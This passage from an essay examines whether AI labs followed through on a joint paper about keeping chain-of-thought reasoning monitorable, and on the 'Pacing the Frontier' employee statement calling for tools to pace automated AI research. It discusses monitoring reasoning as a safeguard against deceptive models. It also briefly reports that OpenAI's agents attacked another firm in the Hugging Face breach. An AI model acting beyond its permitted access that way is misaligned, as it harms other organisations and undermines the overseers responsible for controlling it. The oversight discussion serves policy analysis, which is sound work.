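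OpenAI said in December that it planned to use the evaluations to guide future training decisions about models and data. Korbak and colleagues had asked for roughly this, but an outsider would have trouble finding out whether OpenAI followed through.

OpenAI did all of this after July 2025, but not necessarily because of the joint paper. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, it said it could not train the model's chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users if it wanted to rely on that text for monitoring. In March 2025, Baker and other OpenAI researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning text. Pachocki and Baker then co-wrote both the joint paper and the April 2026 post. The simplest explanation is that the same people had wanted to keep the reasoning text reliable for monitoring all along.

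The promise to publish scores is more likely to reflect the paper's influence. It came nine months later and has much the same condition as the paper's recommendation on system cards. OpenAI's December announcement mentions that researchers across the industry worry about losing monitorability, but doesn't say the joint paper prompted the work. OpenAI may also have influenced the paper, since Baker could have suggested a recommendation that the company already intended to follow.

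Anthropic had also started earlier. Its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reported how often the model's reasoning mentioned a hint that had affected its answer. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed a mistake in the model's reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks and earned rewards for good results. In about 8 percent of episodes, the software that assigned the rewards could see the chain of thought, which Anthropic had meant to prevent. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the mistake, and admitting it was embarrassing, so the disclosure is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a good test score would be. The mistake also suggests that wanting to keep reasoning readable isn't enough to ensure that it stays readable.

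Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety policy already named automatic monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as a possible early safeguard against deceptive models. That October, Scott Emmons, Rohin Shah and two colleagues there proposed a way to score whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether it contains enough to reach the answer. They published the instructions for other developers to use. The joint paper had asked for this kind of test, but the proposal was another staff paper and didn't commit Google to reporting the scores.

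Meta is the hardest lab to draw conclusions about because it had only one author on the paper. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but so do the other three labs, and the Forum's brief on monitorability doesn't bind its members.

To show that the paper changed what labs did, someone would need to compare these four with similar labs whose staff hadn't signed. A fair comparison isn't possible, because researchers who already cared about monitorability were the most likely to become authors, and their labs were the most likely to act anyway. The paper may still have helped those researchers get time and computing power from their managers, because they could point out that competitors' staff were asking for the same thing.

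### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 employee statement, is an open letter rather than a research paper, but two companies took a position on it within about a day. That makes it easier to compare what staff signed with what their employers said.

The statement appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. According to The Decoder, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools"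 needed to pace automated AI research deliberately, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,324 a few days later, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. In the table below, the numbers of signatories come from akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The shares of staff are Andrew Trask's estimates from that evening, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

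| Company | Signatories | Estimated share of staff | Position of the company or its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Demis Hassabis had proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Mark Zuckerberg criticised rivals' warnings the same day |

The remaining 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Amazon and Microsoft. As thezvi pointed out, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

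Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn, so they are rough. The Google figure counts everyone who signed as a Google employee, including someone who worked on cloud services for media companies, but divides by what appears to be the staff of Google DeepMind alone. The true share at DeepMind must be lower. The percentages also don't measure agreement, since many employees may never have seen the statement and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

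Those senior people included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

Signatories' comments show that people with quite different views can sign the same short text. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". His colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, while Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped any new powers for governments would not be "expansive or excessive". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Danny Sawyer of Google feared pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one made in panic.

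Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. From the signatures alone, a reader could tell that he and Carroll both wanted the government to develop some tools, but not that they strongly disagreed about using them.

Some comments were riskier than signing. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, under his own name, that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Readers learn more about Scholz from this comment than from his signature, because the statement he signed blames no company.

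The mild wording was deliberate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He would have preferred a sentence about having the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Thezvi agreed with that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Milder wording attracts more signatures, but readers can then infer less about each signer's views.

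### From signatures to company positions

Anthropic wrote on X, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff." With this post, the company adopted a position that its leaders had signed as individuals, and it cited their signatures to explain its support.

OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on this led by the US government. The next day, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Because OpenAI helped write the staff petition that it endorsed, its endorsement and the 330 OpenAI signatures are not fully independent evidence of support.

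The idea was not entirely new to either company. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman had said on a podcast that development might have to slow. The endorsements made it clearer that these were company views, but the employees who signed were mostly urging something their employers were already open to.

The endorsements also promised very little. Neither company named a date, offered money or described a level of AI ability at which it would slow its own work. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute but did not commit to doing so. If the government did nothing, both companies could continue as before without breaking their word.

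Google's position is less clear. Two weeks before the statement, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described his plan as a personal manifesto. The plan went further than the employees' request, so he is unlikely to have objected to what they asked for. But The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* named only Anthropic and OpenAI as official endorsers, and a manifesto published before the statement can't show how Google responded to it.

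Meta's case is the most useful for predicting a company's position from what its scientists sign. On the day Zhao signed, Zuckerberg published an essay that, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. The Next Web reported that he called rival labs' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom". In September he said that each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, which ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) took as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown. Later that month he still argued that firms could pause on their own if they had safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

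The two positions are compatible, since Zhao asked for tools and Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. But anyone who took the chief scientist's signature as a sign of Meta's direction would have guessed wrong. A research chief's signature is most informative about a company's policy when the question is technical and other executives have no strong opinion. Preserving readable reasoning may be such a question, but the speed of the whole industry isn't, because it affects a company's revenue and its relations with governments.

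By September the leaders of several labs had gone beyond the employees' request. On the 12th Amodei published an essay arguing that AI development had to be paced. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all backed it within nine hours. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working out, and their companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

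### Do these texts cost the companies anything?

Critics said the companies were gaining a good reputation without giving anything up. After the July statement, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "They could just stop." In September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

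The usual answer is that a lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals without making the world much safer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would prefer everyone to slow down. A sincere lab could therefore refuse to slow down alone and still want an agreement. But an insincere lab would also say it wanted one, so a request for coordination doesn't help outsiders tell them apart.

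A sincere lab could also take steps that an insincere one would have reason to avoid. It could let outside inspectors check its training runs now, pay for the tools that governments would need to verify a slowdown, or publish exactly what it would do if its rivals agreed to do the same. The last step would bind the lab if its rivals accepted.

OpenAI took some steps that had commercial downsides. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. In September he announced that it would not go public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Both steps are stronger signals than the July endorsement. But a company whose agents have just attacked another firm has practical reasons to stop and look for the fault, and companies also postpone share offerings for financial reasons.

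Critics can also argue that these texts do harm if they lead politicians to conclude that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose. If so, the companies would have gained something valuable from a few posts on X.

Supporters reply that a published text gives other people something to hold companies to. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers accused the company in August 2025 of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information. Google had signed the commitments as a company, so the lawmakers could compare its conduct with what it had promised. A staff paper wouldn't have supported the same accusation, because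 Google could have answered that its researchers were speaking for themselves.

Staff can use a joint paper in ways that outsiders can't. A researcher at OpenAI who is told to train a model in a way that would make its reasoning harder to read can show a manager what the company's chief scientist recommended in the paper. The manager can still overrule the objection, but not as easily as if it came from the researcher alone. Such arguments rarely become public, so it is hard to know how often they succeed.

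A text's usefulness for this purpose depends on its wording. Outsiders can't show that a company failed to "consider" monitorability, and *Pacing the Frontier* requested action only from governments, so it gives no way to check a company's conduct. Guan and colleagues' promise to publish monitorability results is much easier to check, because readers can look for them in each new OpenAI system card for a frontier reasoning model.
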